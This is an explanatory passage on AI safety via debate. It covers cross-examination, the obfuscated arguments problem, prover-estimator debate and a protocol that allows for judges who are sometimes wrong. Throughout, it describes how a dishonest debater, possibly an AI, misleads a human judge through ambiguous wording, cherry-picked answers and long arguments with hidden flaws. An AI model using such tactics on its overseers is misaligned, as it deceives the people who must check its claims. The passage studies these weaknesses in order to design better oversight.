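The format made evasion harder but ambiguity more useful to dishonest debaters. In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the displacement of the ice and air together doesn't. The debater could therefore claim to mean the ice alone if the opponent challenged the increase, and the ice and air together if the opponent challenged the spill.

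Cross-examination was designed for this problem. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" included the air. Either answer makes one step of the argument false, and if different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

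In theory, cross-examination greatly extends the range of problems debate can settle. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the original debate game can settle problems in PSPACE. Adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are so long that checking one takes exponential time.

The practical evidence is more limited. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but don't report how much it improved accuracy. Unlike AI debaters, which are easy to copy, their human debaters couldn't be copied, so one version of the rules had people rewind the debate whenever a debater gave an answer the opponent hadn't expected. Rewinding works only if both sides act in good faith.

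The rules also let a debater ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer they liked. If an honest debater words an answer badly 5% of the time, an opponent with ten tries has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer to quote. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer, but would take more of the judge's time.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

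Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows what is wrong with an argument, but sometimes the debater knows only that something is wrong. Elizabeth Barnes had this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. According to an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, one pipe would squirt further. She believed that any difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but she couldn't find the flaw in the argument.

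Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). They illustrate it with a very large number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors below some value *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

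In the earlier dispute about how many primes there are below 1,024, ten halvings were enough because the honest debater always knew which half contained the error. If the honest debater has to guess each time, and only one of the 1,024 final steps is wrong, the chance of reaching it is one in 1,024. With 20 halvings, the chance would be about one in a million. The judge would almost always check a true statement and decide for the liar.

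Dishonest debaters can do this without cryptography, using a general method that Barnes and Christiano describe. The debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue for the claim, use it to support their answer, and repeat. Eventually the argument probably contains false claims, but the debater doesn't know which ones. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

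The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano partly worked out two honest arguments, and each already had more than 20 steps. In one of them, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side.

This weakens one of the original reasons for trusting debate. Irving and colleagues argued that if an agent's best objection fails, its other objections would probably fail too. But an opponent who can't find the flaw in an argument may lose with a weak objection even though a decisive one exists.

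One way to make a judge harder to mislead is to have the first debater write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the second debater can then search the whole argument and point to one wrong step, so the judge has to check only that step. But an AI system may reach an answer by shortcuts people can't follow, and writing out the same reasoning in steps people can judge might take far too long.

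The same post considers letting the second debater set a test. In the example with secret primes, the second debater could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the first debater about the factors. If the copy claims to know the answer but gets it wrong, the first debater has probably been bluffing too. This works only for questions that the second debater can create together with their answers, and the copy could avoid being caught by saying it doesn't know.

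### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a different solution, which they first proposed in 2025. Their protocol no longer requires the second debater to find the flaw:

1. The first debater, the prover, answers a question and breaks the argument into smaller claims.
2. The second debater, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true.
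3. The prover picks one claim and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
5. A person checks the claim at the end.

In the last round, a prover who says the estimate is too low receives *z* − *p*, where *p* is the estimate and *z* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A prover who says it is too high receives *p* − *z*. The estimator receives the negative of the prover's amount. In earlier rounds, the protocol uses the estimator's next set of estimates in place of the person's answer, so the estimator also loses if its estimates are inconsistent in a direction the prover predicts.

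Suppose a dishonest argument has ten claims, one of them is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. An honest prover who knows that all ten claims are true gains 0.1 every time. So a dishonest prover no longer gains from a flaw that nobody can find.

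Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold a dishonest prover's average reward close to zero without solving problems the prover can't solve. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about individual claims create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

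In one example, two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. Reversing the majority would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives a ρ of 4. A 5% chance of error in each study therefore creates at most a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, so a 5% chance of error in each step could add up to a 50% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

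The protocol rejects a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable version of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the estimator can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. A long mathematical proof is one example, and they suggest debaters could give mathematical claims to a computer proof checker instead.

The estimator could also require a lot of computation. In the proof, the size of its task includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten. The proof gives an upper limit, so a trained estimator might need much less computation.

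The protocol is not yet a tested training method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present mathematical results and no experiments, and the 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. They leave open how to adapt the protocol to language models and how often real arguments are stable.

### Allowing for a judge who is sometimes wrong

A debate can reduce a large dispute to one small question, but the person who answers that question can still be wrong. Having several people answer reduces the effect of random mistakes, but they may all make the same mistake. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to allow for such shared mistakes, provided people are wrong about only a small share of questions, even if nobody knows which ones.

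One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. The protocol works as follows:

1. The designers choose a collection of questions and a limit ε, such as 1%, on the share that people get wrong.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as ones that people might get wrong. It can mark no more than ε of the collection.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
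4. If the debate reaches an unmarked question, the human answer stands.

If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only when she has an argument that survives any set of errors within the limit. An argument that depends on a single human answer will usually fail, because Bob can mark that question. Alice needs enough separate support that Bob can't undermine all of it.

Bob's rule might have to cover too many questions for him to write it down in full. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Cliff decides whether to mark each question and is reset after each one, so his decisions can't depend on earlier ones. Random samples from the collection show whether Cliff marks too many. Cliff must have planned his choices before the debate begins, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

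The choice of the collection of questions causes a deeper problem. If it contains questions that people ordinarily meet, trained debaters may steer towards unusual ones that people answer much less accurately. The designers could instead observe which questions trained debaters reach and use those, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could measure ε. Researchers can count human errors only on questions whose correct answers they know, and debate is most useful when the answers are unknown. Dai also worried that the limit might give Bob too much power. Suppose, for illustration, that the collection has a million questions and the limit is 1%. Bob can mark 10,000 of them, which might include every question relevant to the debate. Alice could then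 lose even if she is right and people would answer every question correctly.

A reply to Dai suggests two ways to set the limit. The first is to give some questions to teams of experts with more time and see how often they disagree with ordinary judges. This gives a partial estimate, but it misses mistakes the experts share, and the designers still need to know which questions to sample.

The second method is to raise the limit until the system can no longer do useful work, then lower it slightly. According to the reply, this "isn't amazing". It measures how much error the system can allow for while remaining useful, not how often people are wrong. If the system can't do useful work with a limit above 2%, but people are wrong about 5% of the questions, the debates may appear to run normally even though the guarantee no longer holds.
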